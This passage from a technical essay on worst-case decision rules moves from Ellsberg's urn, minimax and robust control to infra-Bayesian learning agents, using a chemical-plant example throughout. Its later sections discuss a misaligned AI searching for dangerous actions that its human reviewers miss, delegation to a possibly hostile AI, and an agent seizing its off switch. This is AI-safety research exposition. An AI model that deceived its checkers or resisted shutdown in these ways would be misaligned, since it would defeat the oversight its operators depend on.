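which treats the records as if they contained $\sqrt n$ extra batches, half of them faulty. With 5 faults in 10,000 batches, this gives about 1 in 184 instead of 1 in 2,000. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, the expected squared error is about 490 times that of the plain proportion. The minimax estimate protects against rates near one half, where estimation is hardest, and no plant has a rate like that. If the designers instead divide the squared error by $p(1-p)$, the plain proportion becomes minimax. A worst-case rule is only as sensible as the loss and the list that go into it.

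### Ellsberg's urns

Designers usually know something about their environments, even if they can't settle on one prior. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, published by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, describes choices that seem to reflect this partial knowledge. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you win $100 if your bet is right.

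| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires it to be less probable. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay out on yellow.

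This could be a mistake, but Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people wanted to keep their choices after working through the conflict with the axioms. Savage was among them the last time Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg thought that people care about the quality of their information as well as about probabilities, and he called poor or conflicting information ambiguous. Plain maximin doesn't explain the pattern, because every bet has the same worst outcome, winning nothing. Minimax regret doesn't either, because the two pairs of bets have identical regrets. The subjects are only partly ignorant, since they know that a third of the balls are red, and this leaves a set of reasonable distributions.

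### The worst prior in a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, turned this into a rule. The person has a credal set $C$ of distributions, values each act $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the set, and picks the act with the highest value:

$$\max_{f}\ \min_{P\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

The last column of the table gives these values for Ellsberg's bets, and they produce exactly the common pattern of choices.

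Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, much as Savage derived expected utility. They kept completeness, transitivity, continuity and the requirement that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They weakened independence, so that mixing two acts with a third must preserve their ranking only when the third act has the same result in every state. They also added uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. In the urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest value of zero, but letting a fair coin decide between them gives a 1 in 3 chance of winning whatever the mix of balls. Ordinary independence does not allow an agent to prefer this hedge to both bets.

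Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions represent them. $C$ is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts. Like Savage's prior, this set may come entirely from the person's choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention a more objective reading, in which $C$ contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. On that reading, the axioms support Wald's minimax rule.

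Suppose the plant's designers can defend only the claim that $p$ lies between 0.0001 and 0.01.

| Option | $p=0.0001$ | $p=0.01$ | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| New procedure | 9.899 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask the engineer | 8.9996 | 8.96 | 8.96 |
| Standard procedure | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under this rule, asking is the best choice. Compared with using the new procedure, asking loses the designers about 0.9 per batch if faults are as rare as they could be, and gains them 9.06 if faults are as common as they could be. The possible loss seems small for that protection. Plain maximin over the two kinds of batch would have selected the standard procedure and given up about 3 per batch, so the designers can remove most of the excess caution by specifying even a range of probabilities.

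### A penalty instead of a boundary

A credal set has a hard edge: a fault rate of 0.01 counts in full and a rate of 0.0101 doesn't count at all. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, borrowing from control engineering, replaced the edge with a price. The designers name one prior $P$ that they roughly trust. An imaginary opponent may swap it for any distribution $Q$, but pays a penalty of $\theta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$. The value of an option is then

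$$\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[u]+\theta\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}\;=\;-\theta\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-u/\theta}\big].$$

With $p=1/2{,}000$ and $\theta=100$, the value of the new procedure is

$$-100\log\!\big(0.9995\,e^{-0.1}+0.0005\,e^{10}\big)\approx-248.$$

The opponent gains by raising the chance of a fault from 0.05% to about 92%, even after a penalty of about 676. Asking still has a value of about 8.998, because distorting the fault rate barely affects it, so the designers ask.

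The answer depends on $\theta$, and I don't see where most designers would get a value for it. Above roughly 810, the formula again favors the new procedure. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the formula becomes expected utility under $P$, and as $\theta$ shrinks to zero, it becomes maximin over the outcomes $P$ gives some probability. An outcome with no probability under $P$ doesn't affect the result at any $\theta$, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite.

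The formula also makes the two standards harder to tell apart. Maximising it is the same as maximising the expected value of $-e^{-u/\theta}$, so an agent that uses it with a fixed prior is an expected utility maximiser that gives large losses more weight than $u$ alone would. Designers who are unsure of their prior could therefore end up building the same agent as designers who are just strongly averse to explosions.

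### Optimal controllers and robust ones

Control engineers faced a similar choice with more than money at stake. A controller measures a system and adjusts it, as an autopilot does. Together they form a loop, which is stable if disturbances die away and unstable if they grow, whether because of the controller's corrections or the system's own tendencies. In LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) design, the designers model the system as linear with Gaussian noise and compute the controller with the lowest expected quadratic cost. If they believe the model, that controller is designer-belief optimal.

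A stability margin is the amount by which the real system can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable. Controllers of this kind have good margins if they can measure the full state of a continuously running system. But usually they have to estimate part of it from noisy sensors, and in 1978 the engineer John Doyle showed that the guarantee then vanishes. In Doyle's example, $q$ is the weight that the designers put on deviations and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbances they expect. The optimal controller has two gains,

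$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

If the actuator responds $m$ times as strongly as in the model, the loop can be stable only if $(m-1)fd<1$. With $q=\sigma=60$ both gains are 10, so an actuator slightly more than 1% too strong makes the loop unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink the margin towards zero. The optimisation correctly solved the problem the designers specified, but that problem included only noise and not actuator error, so the optimisation sacrificed the margin for performance.

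H-infinity design starts from the possible error. The designers describe the real system as their model plus an unknown stable part $\Delta$, and write $M$ for the rest of the loop, as seen from $\Delta$. The norm $\|M\|_\infty$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can amplify an oscillation of any frequency. The small-gain condition is that, if $M$ is stable too, the whole loop stays stable whenever

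$$\|M\|_\infty\,\|\Delta\|_\infty<1.$$

If $\|M\|_\infty=\gamma$, the loop stays stable under every error smaller than $1/\gamma$, whatever its form, because a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop and so can't build up. The goal of H-infinity design is to find the controller with the smallest $\gamma$.

Suppose the temperature of the plant's reactor drifts from its target so that the deviation $x$ doubles every minute without cooling. The controller applies cooling in proportion to the deviation, with gain $k$, but the real effect may be off by a fraction $\delta$:

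$$x_{t+1}=2x_t-k(1+\delta)x_t+\text{noise}.$$

Here $\gamma=k/(1-|2-k|)$ for any $k$ between 1 and 3.

| | Least cooling effort | Smallest $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $k$ | 1.5 | 2 |
| Average squared cooling, in units of noise variance | 3 | 4 |
| $\gamma$ | 3 | 2 |
| Errors it survives | below 1/3 | below 1/2 |
| Deviation each minute if cooling is 40% too weak | grows by 10% | shrinks by 20% |

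If the model is right, the robust controller uses a third more effort than necessary for as long as the plant runs. But only the robust controller keeps the reactor under control if a pump loses 40% of its power. The guarantee is about stability, and here the catastrophe the designers care about happens to be an unstable reactor.

### Is this too cautious?

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in 1975 with an example about jobs. You can take a dull, badly paid job in the city where you live or an excellent one in another city, but the excellent job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin you would have to take the dull job, however safe flying is, and by the same reasoning you could never cross a road.

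I think this is decisive against maximin over outcomes, at least for anyone with some idea of the probabilities. It has much less force against maxmin expected utility, which lets a traveller take the flight if they are sure that the chance of a crash is below one in a million. But Harsanyi's objection applies again if the credal set is very wide, as it will be for a team that refuses to rule anything out.

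The result then depends on how the designers choose the set. In the plant, only the set's upper end $\bar p$ matters. Designers whose set runs from 0.0001 to 0.01 act as if they believed $p = 0.01$, so a critic could say they have only replaced one shaky number with another.

One reply is that a limit can be easier to defend than an estimate, and asking is the best option for any $\bar p$ between 1 in 1,006 and 3 in 4. Another is that the set isn't equivalent to any single prior once there are other decisions to make. If the plant can scrap batches and claim on its insurance, as in Section 2, the worst fault rate for that option is the lowest one, because scrapping loses 50 on a sound batch. The designers therefore judge the new procedure as if faults were common and the insurance claim as if they were rare, which is consistently cautious but doesn't correspond to any one belief.

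### Changing one's mind on schedule

These rules can be inconsistent over time, which seems to me a harder problem. In Ellsberg's urn, with a prize worth 1, an agent using maxmin expected utility prefers to bet on black or yellow, with a lowest expected value of 2/3, over red or yellow, with a lowest expected value of 1/3. But if someone tells it whether the ball is yellow before it commits, its preference can reverse. Both bets win if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the agent updates every distribution in its set, and it now prefers red because the chance of red ranges from 1/3 to 1, while the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3.

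So whatever the agent hears, it will end up holding the bet on red or yellow, which it ranked lower at the start. Because it foresees this, it would pay up to a third of the prize not to be told. I. J. Good's argument that free information never hurts fails here because it assumes a single prior.

The designers can avoid this by choosing a whole policy in advance and having the agent stick to it. On hearing "not yellow", the agent would bet on black because the original plan said so, although its updated set recommends red. The reason for betting on black then lies partly in what would have happened if the ball had been yellow. *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (2013) objects to Wald's rule for a closely related reason. It argues that the rule violates the principle of conditionality, which roughly requires conclusions to depend on the data actually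 observed. Bayesians don't normally face this choice, because their best plan in advance agrees with their best action after updating. Sticking to the plan seems tolerable for designers who fix a policy before switching the agent on, but it is harder to accept when people expect the agent to explain its actions one at a time.

### Outside the set

Every bound in this section holds only for a stated set of cases. If the reactor's pump loses 60% of its power, the robust controller fails too, and the deviation grows by 20% a minute. The designers set the tolerable error at one half, which is the most any proportional controller can tolerate here. They were assuming that the pump's power would be off by no more than that, and they could be wrong.

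Options differ a lot in how they perform just outside the set, though, and designers can check this. Suppose the plant's designers have ruled out fault rates above 1 in 100, and the plant then switches to the small supplier from Section 4, which raises the rate to 1 in 20. Asking still earns 8.8 per batch, while the new procedure would lose 40.5, as before. A guarantee is worth more if performance declines slowly once its assumptions fail, but the minimax formula by itself doesn't distinguish it from one where performance drops sharply.

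### Adversaries and bad luck

People who work on AI safety often assume that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) argues that they do this for several reasons, which they tend to mix up.

One reason to plan for the worst case is that something may be optimising against you. If a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the AI will look for an action whose danger they miss. The fact that only a tiny share of possible actions would be devastating is then not reassuring. A separate reason is that most of the available options may be bad, even if nobody is trying to pick a bad one. Shlegeris gives the example of training, where the usual algorithm adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors and doesn't select for danger. If half of the systems it might find were safe, there would be about a 50%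 chance of getting a safe one.

Removing some of the dangers helps far more against chance than against an adversary. Suppose 500 of a plant's million possible settings would cause an explosion, and a review eliminates 495 of them. If settings come up at random, the review cuts the risk from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 200,000. But an adversary who knows the remaining five will use one of them, so against that adversary the review achieves almost nothing. Making dangerous options rarer lowers the probability of an accident, but it doesn't stop an adversary who can still find one.

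Shlegeris gives other reasons, which concern where to direct effort. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, because a scheme that survives this will also work in easier conditions. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely may focus on scenarios that are worse than expected, because help makes the most difference where the odds of disaster are close to even. Unlikely failures can also add up. If a hundred independent failures each have a 2 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 18%.

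These reasons call for different answers to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. Someone who fears an adversary can agree that the action would be strange and reply that the adversary is looking for such actions. Someone who thinks bad options are common has to argue about how common they are. The cryptographer can concede that the scenario is improbable without weakening the argument. I find this the most useful test in the debate, because people often make a minimax argument sound urgent by invoking an adversary when it actually depends on bad options being common.

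### Proofs that a bad proxy exists

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what a training process would have to guarantee to rule out a disastrous objective. In their model, the agent's value function $g$ is a proxy for the human value function $f$. They call $g$ catastrophic if optimising it ever more powerfully drives the expected value of $f$ to its lowest possible level, regardless of the starting point or optimisation method.

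In the simplest case there are finitely many states of the world, and training guarantees only that $f$ and $g$ disagree on at most a share $\beta$ of them. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee whenever $\beta$ is large enough to allow a single disagreement. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches and agrees with people about three of the four settings, but gives the top score to the one that makes the trains crash. Twenty switches have over a million settings, and one wrong value is still enough. If people regard many settings as perfect, $\beta$ can be larger, because a catastrophic proxy also has to undervalue all of those settings (in the usual case, where people assign at least three different values).

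The result is starker when states vary continuously. Some catastrophic proxy then satisfies the condition, no matter how small the permitted disagreement is or how rarely it may occur. Cross and colleagues build one by adding a very thin spike to $f$ at the worst state. Random tests rarely land on the spike, but a powerful optimiser finds it.

In the last model, the agent cares about everything that people care about but trades the goods off differently. For example, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some combinations of the two are efficient, meaning that neither can improve without reducing the other. Under some proxy that values both goods, the best combination is the efficient one that people like least, even if that means serving a great many meals that nobody enjoys.

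Cross and colleagues say that these worst-case theorems establish that a bad proxy exists, not that training is likely to produce it, and they describe the spiked proxy as unnatural. To put a probability on catastrophe, they would need a prior over the proxies that training produces. A bias towards simple functions is an obvious candidate, but changing the programming language that defines simplicity can give any particular function almost any probability. Leike and Hutter used this freedom to build their bad priors. By Shlegeris's distinction, proving that the spiked proxy exists is enough only if something is steering training towards it. Otherwise the theorems show that a certain kind of test can't deliver a guarantee, but not how large the risk is.

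### The price of trusting an AI that may be hostile

Designers don't have to choose between the best case and the worst. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, work out which combinations of the two they can get when they delegate to an AI that is either fully aligned or fully opposed to them. (Herrmann and colleagues, by contrast, average over the agents one might be dealing with, which requires probabilities for them.)

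The AI decides which patients receive a treatment. A successful treatment is worth 1, a failed one −1, and no treatment 0. The designers know the success rate in each group of patients, but not how other facts about a patient predict success. They fix the share of each group that the AI must treat, and they limit how informative its data can be by setting a lowest and a highest success probability that any data could reveal. In the best case, the AI pursues the designers' goals and the unknown facts are as favorable to those goals as possible. In the worst case, the AI works against the designers and the unknown facts are as unfavorable as possible.

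In one example, the treatment helps 4/9 of patients. If the AI may use any data and must treat 4/9 of the patients, an aligned AI treats exactly those who benefit, for a payoff of 4/9, and a hostile one treats only people who don't, for a payoff of −4/9. Whenever the AI's data is unrestricted, each unit of improvement in the best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by one unit. Changing the treatment rate changes both payoffs but not this one-for-one tradeoff. A designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case does best to exclude the AI and treat nobody.

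Designers can reduce the worst-case loss by limiting the data. Suppose they choose data that can never reveal a success probability below 1/3, though it may reveal certain success, and have the AI treat 1/6 of the patients. The best case is now a gain of 1/6. In the worst case, a third of the treatments work, so the loss is 1/18. The designer with the 5/8 weight values this at 1/36, which is above zero, and Fudenberg and Liang prove that this designer can do no better. More generally, where treatment usually fails, designers should let the AI identify the people who will clearly benefit and restrict what it can learn about who will be harmed. Where treatment usually works, they should do the reverse. As they become more cautious, they should withdraw the AI first from the groups where the right default is most obvious, and last from those where success and failure are about equally likely.

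The one-for-one exchange depends on equal stakes, and the plant's stakes are far from equal. Suppose there is no engineer and 1 batch in 2,000 is faulty, so the default is the new procedure. The designers let an AI pick 1 batch in 2,000 to run by the standard procedure instead. An aligned AI picks the faulty batches and raises the average payoff by 0.503, while a hostile AI picks sound ones and lowers it by 0.002. Now suppose 1 batch in 100 is faulty, so the default is the standard procedure, and the AI may pick 99% of the batches for the new one. An aligned AI leaves out the faulty batches and raises the average payoff by 3.96, while a hostile AI includes them all and lowers it by 6.14.

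By this calculation, letting the AI hold batches back is worthwhile unless the designers put more than 99.6% of the weight on the worst case, but letting it send batches ahead is worthwhile only if that weight is below about 39%. Designers can therefore often let an AI of unknown loyalty stop things even when they put too much weight on the worst case to let it start them. The comparison assumes a single decision and an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and learning about the AI from its record for later work. Their model also takes the weight on the worst case as given, so designers who want to base it on how likely the AI is to be hostile still need a belief about that likelihood.

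## How can a learning agent reason about worst cases?

Most guarantees for learning agents assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent in the real world can't satisfy this assumption, because the world is bigger than the agent and contains it. A hypothesis that described the whole world exactly would have to describe the agent, including the hypothesis itself. Other learners cause a similar problem. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) imagine Alice and Bob playing a game in which each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it, and if Alice's strategy is outside the class, all of Bob's hypotheses are false.

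Infra-Bayesianism is the main attempt to give a learning agent worst-case guarantees in this situation. Vanessa Kosoy, whose debate with Jessica Taylor over regret bounds appears in Section 2, supplied most of the ideas. Alexander Appel (Diffractor) wrote them up and filled in the proofs. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel explains that the aim is good behaviour in any environment with some simple properties an agent can exploit, even if the rest is too complex to model.

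### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Low regret on every hypothesis does not ensure sensible behaviour when all the hypotheses are false. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives an example in which one of two actions is always worse. The agent assumes that each observation depends only on its latest action. Its policy takes the worse action while the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action when the pattern first breaks. A long alternating run is very improbable under every hypothesis, so the policy's expected regret is tiny. But if the real observations do keep alternating, the agent takes the worse action forever. A larger class of hypotheses would cover this pattern, but it would always miss others.

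An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a closed, convex set of probability distributions to each thing the agent might do. For example, a hypothesis can require every second observation to be 0 and leave everything else open by including every distribution that meets this requirement. The agent evaluates a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, as in maxmin expected utility. Infra-Bayesians describe this as an imaginary opponent, called Murphy, picking the worst distribution.

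For repeated decisions, Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret over $T$ rounds under a hypothesis $M$ as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big).$$

Here $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward that $M$ allows for action $a$, and $\theta$ ranges over all environments consistent with $M$. The benchmark is therefore the expected reward an agent could guarantee if it knew $M$ but not what Murphy would do. As with minimax regret, a hypothesis under which no action helps has no effect on the agent's choice.

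In the chemical plant, a hypothesis might state only that the chance of a fault never exceeds 1 in 20. The chance may vary from batch to batch for any reason, including the agent's own past actions. The benchmark is then 8.8 per batch, which the agent can guarantee by asking the engineer. The designers in Section 4 who assumed a constant fault rate were wrong as soon as the plant changed supplier, but this weaker hypothesis would still have been true.

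Several such hypotheses can be true at once. If the chance of a fault also never exceeds 1 in 10,000, the new procedure guarantees 9.899 per batch. An agent with low regret under both hypotheses must come close to that higher figure in the long run.

Partial hypotheses also remove some of the hidden failures. Suppose the agent dislikes seeing a 1, and its observations are 1 at positions not divisible by any square above 1, and 0 elsewhere. Its policy might go wrong on exactly this sequence. Matolcsi considers the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and anything can happen otherwise. Under this hypothesis, Murphy could show a 1 at two thirds of positions. Producing the special sequence lowers that share only to about 61%, but makes the agent err every time. Murphy would accept this exchange in Matolcsi's example, so a policy with low regret under the hypothesis can't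 have the flaw.

### Keeping track of what might have happened

Section 5 described an agent that changes its mind about Ellsberg's urn because it updates each distribution in its set separately. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this with a different update rule. An example from Diffractor shows what the rule must do.

An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side showing and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, if the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". If the coin shows tails, it earns 0.5 for either answer. The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" earns more in Copy and doesn't change the reward in Reverse Heads, so only the response to heads is in doubt.

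| Stage | Response to heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Before the coin lands | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After heads, ordinary conditioning | "Tails" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After heads, ordinary conditioning | "Heads" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After heads, infra-Bayesian update | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| After heads, infra-Bayesian update | "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

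Before the coin lands, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever it shows. After heads, ordinary conditioning makes the two responses look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. This happens because conditioning discards what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which was 1 in Copy but only 0.5 in Reverse Heads. The higher reward after tails in Copy is why the agent can accept a bad result there after heads.

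The infra-Bayesian rule stores this information. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for finite problems. Each element of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is an offset. It assigns a reward function $f$ the value

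$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b,$$

and the agent uses the lowest such value in the set. Let $L$ equal 1 on histories that fit a new observation and 0 on the rest, and let $g$ be the total reward in each history. The update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

The first part keeps only the branches that are still possible, at their original weight. The second part adds the expected reward from the ruled-out branches to the offset. A final step shifts and rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1, which doesn't change the ranking of actions.

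In the example, both environments keep a weight of 1/2 after heads. The offsets are 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads. Saying "tails" is then worth $0.5\times 0+0.5=0.5$ in Copy and $0.5\times 1+0.25=0.75$ in Reverse Heads, the same values as before the coin landed.

The rule also gives a consistent answer for Ellsberg's urn. Both bets would have won on a yellow ball, so when the agent hears that the ball isn't yellow, the offset for each possible mix of balls is the chance of drawing yellow from that mix. The bet on black keeps its lowest value of 2/3 and the bet on red keeps its lowest value of 1/3, so the agent sticks with black.

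With a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several, the right action also depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, so the agent has to remember its plans for them. For example, if it had planned to say "heads" when the coin showed tails, the offset for Copy would be 0, and "heads" would be the better response to heads.

### Regret bounds and their conditions

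The simplest positive result is for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and nothing carries over from one round to the next. Matolcsi shows that an agent can bring its average regret towards zero by mostly taking the action with the best average reward so far and trying the others less and less often. Murphy can make a bad action look good for a while, but only by giving the agent high rewards when it takes that action. Once the high rewards stop, the action's average falls and the agent switches.

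*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extends this to infinitely many actions. In one example, a controller sets the timing of traffic lights each day. The average number of trips on one road is fixed but unknown, and so is the average total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The split between the beach and the cinema can vary unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Standard methods need either stable behaviour or a regular relation between the timings and the rewards, and this example has neither. The regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly as $\sqrt N$ over $N$ days, so the average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero. Kosoy says this result requires a weaker benchmark, in which the controller learns to match the best timings for worst-case drivers rather than the best for the drivers it actually meets.

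Appel and Kosoy go further and allow each decision to be a policy for a whole episode, with changing states inside it. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ episodes, their regret bound is

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The previous best bound was $\tilde O(H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2})$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new one is smaller once $T$ exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that takes 400 million episodes. The weaker benchmark matters here too, because regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

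These algorithms may take far too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak give the first one that runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It covers bandits in which actions and outcomes are points in a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The constraints must also not come close to being tangent to the ball. Regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, improved the rate from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants.

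Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out a fast algorithm. One such generalisation replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

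The learner assumes the worst outcome each hypothesis allows, but it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. In the simpler version of the algorithm, it keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible and chooses the action whose worst outcome in that region is best. The region starts small and grows only when observations fall outside it, so the learner overestimates actions until experience proves it wrong. If it has no idea what an action might lead to, it tries that action first.

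That is a reasonable way to learn if mistakes are recoverable, and all these results assume that they are. Each round of a bandit problem starts afresh, as does each of Appel and Kosoy's episodes. Matolcsi reports a more general theorem by Kosoy for environments with finitely many states, but it rules out traps by requiring that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. An infra-Bayesian agent, like any other, has no safe way to learn which button on the panel leads to heaven and which to hell.

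The bounds also give little protection against large but recoverable losses. Appel and Kosoy scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, whereas payoffs in the plant run from −1000 to 10. Even if the regret bound were exactly $\sqrt T$ on their scale, it would be $1010\sqrt T$ in the plant's units. Over a million batches, that allows a total shortfall of about 1.01 million, or roughly 1,000 disasters. The average allowed per batch is 1.01, still slightly more than the engineer's fee.

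Another limit, described in Kosoy's 2023 account of the research programme, is that an environment can be simple to describe and still take a very long time to learn. If rewards are locked behind a 30-bit password, the agent needs about half a billion guesses on average, although the password adds only 30 bits to the description. Any regret bound based on description length must therefore grow steeply with that length.

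### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corner points of its set, because only these can determine a policy's lowest value. Updating never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow. At each step the agent finds the lowest value of each candidate policy, acts on the policy whose lowest value is highest, and updates every point. When the set contained a single point, the agent matched an ordinary Bayesian agent exactly in four test environments.

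In the most relevant test, one of two slot machines pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of costing 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine pays more often, but none to whether the world is risky.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
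|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who believes 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped machine. If so, the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically kept pulling that machine until a catastrophe occurred. Posterior sampling, the method from Section 2, barely helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. The infra-Bayesian agent still had a 4% rate because it had to find out which machine paid more.

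Its caution greatly reduced its earnings when the world was almost certainly safe. A median regret of 39.6 means it used the worse machine on about 99 of 100 pulls, earning around 30 when 70 was available.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Bayesian, because the one in the third row was wrong about the chance of a risky world by a factor of 99. For an agent that knows which machine pays more, avoiding the trapped one has the higher expected reward whenever that chance exceeds 4%, so a Bayesian who started at 5% would also have had good reason to be careful. The test does show that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need an estimate of this chance.

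These problems are very small, each with finitely many outcomes and no state that carries over between rounds, yet the agent's regret grows linearly with time. The agent also chose the better policy in Newcomb's problem, where the reward depends on a prediction of its policy, but it knew the problem's structure in advance and had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large sets of hypotheses and planning over several steps for later work.

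### Who chooses the sets, and is the bound high enough?

An infra-Bayesian agent can learn which of its hypotheses hold, but the designers still have to provide them. Matolcsi doubts that a short list would be enough. For example, an agent may have learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and otherwise expect Murphy to make everything as bad as possible. If the rain then stops or the agent finds a coin in its pocket, Murphy could be tricking it into touching the stove. But if enough good things happen, their benefit to the agent outweighs the harm of a burn, so a trick can't explain them and neither can any of the agent's hypotheses. Low regret then no longer restricts what the agent does, so it could touch the stove.

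Matolcsi argues that adding hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be on average does not solve the problem, because an average must be taken over some period. If good and bad spells keep getting longer, they will eventually break any limit set for a fixed period. A limit on the average over the agent's whole lifetime would cover them, but the agent might have to spend a large part of its life testing it. Matolcsi concludes that the current guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory, and that useful hypotheses may have to describe the world in considerable detail.

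A guarantee can also be too low to be useful. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, one machine pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities can change every round. The agent always chooses the second machine, which guarantees at least 0.4. It would do so even if the probability had been 0.7 for the first machine and 0.4 for the second in every round so far, because past probabilities don't constrain the next round's. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine at the start, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

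Appel and Kosoy's framework offers a partial answer, because the agent can become less pessimistic if its hypotheses include a true hypothesis that is more favorable. For example, if the agent also considers the hypothesis that the first machine always pays at least 0.7, and this is true, low regret requires it to earn close to 0.7. But the designers must still decide how much regularity to assume, and in the plant a guarantee below 6 would be worse than having no agent.

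### Does a good score make an agent safe?

In a wider research programme, Kosoy starts from a property that would make an AI safe and then looks for an algorithm that provably has it. If the score measures what people want, an agent with a good enough regret bound won't seize control of its off switch, because that would lower its score.

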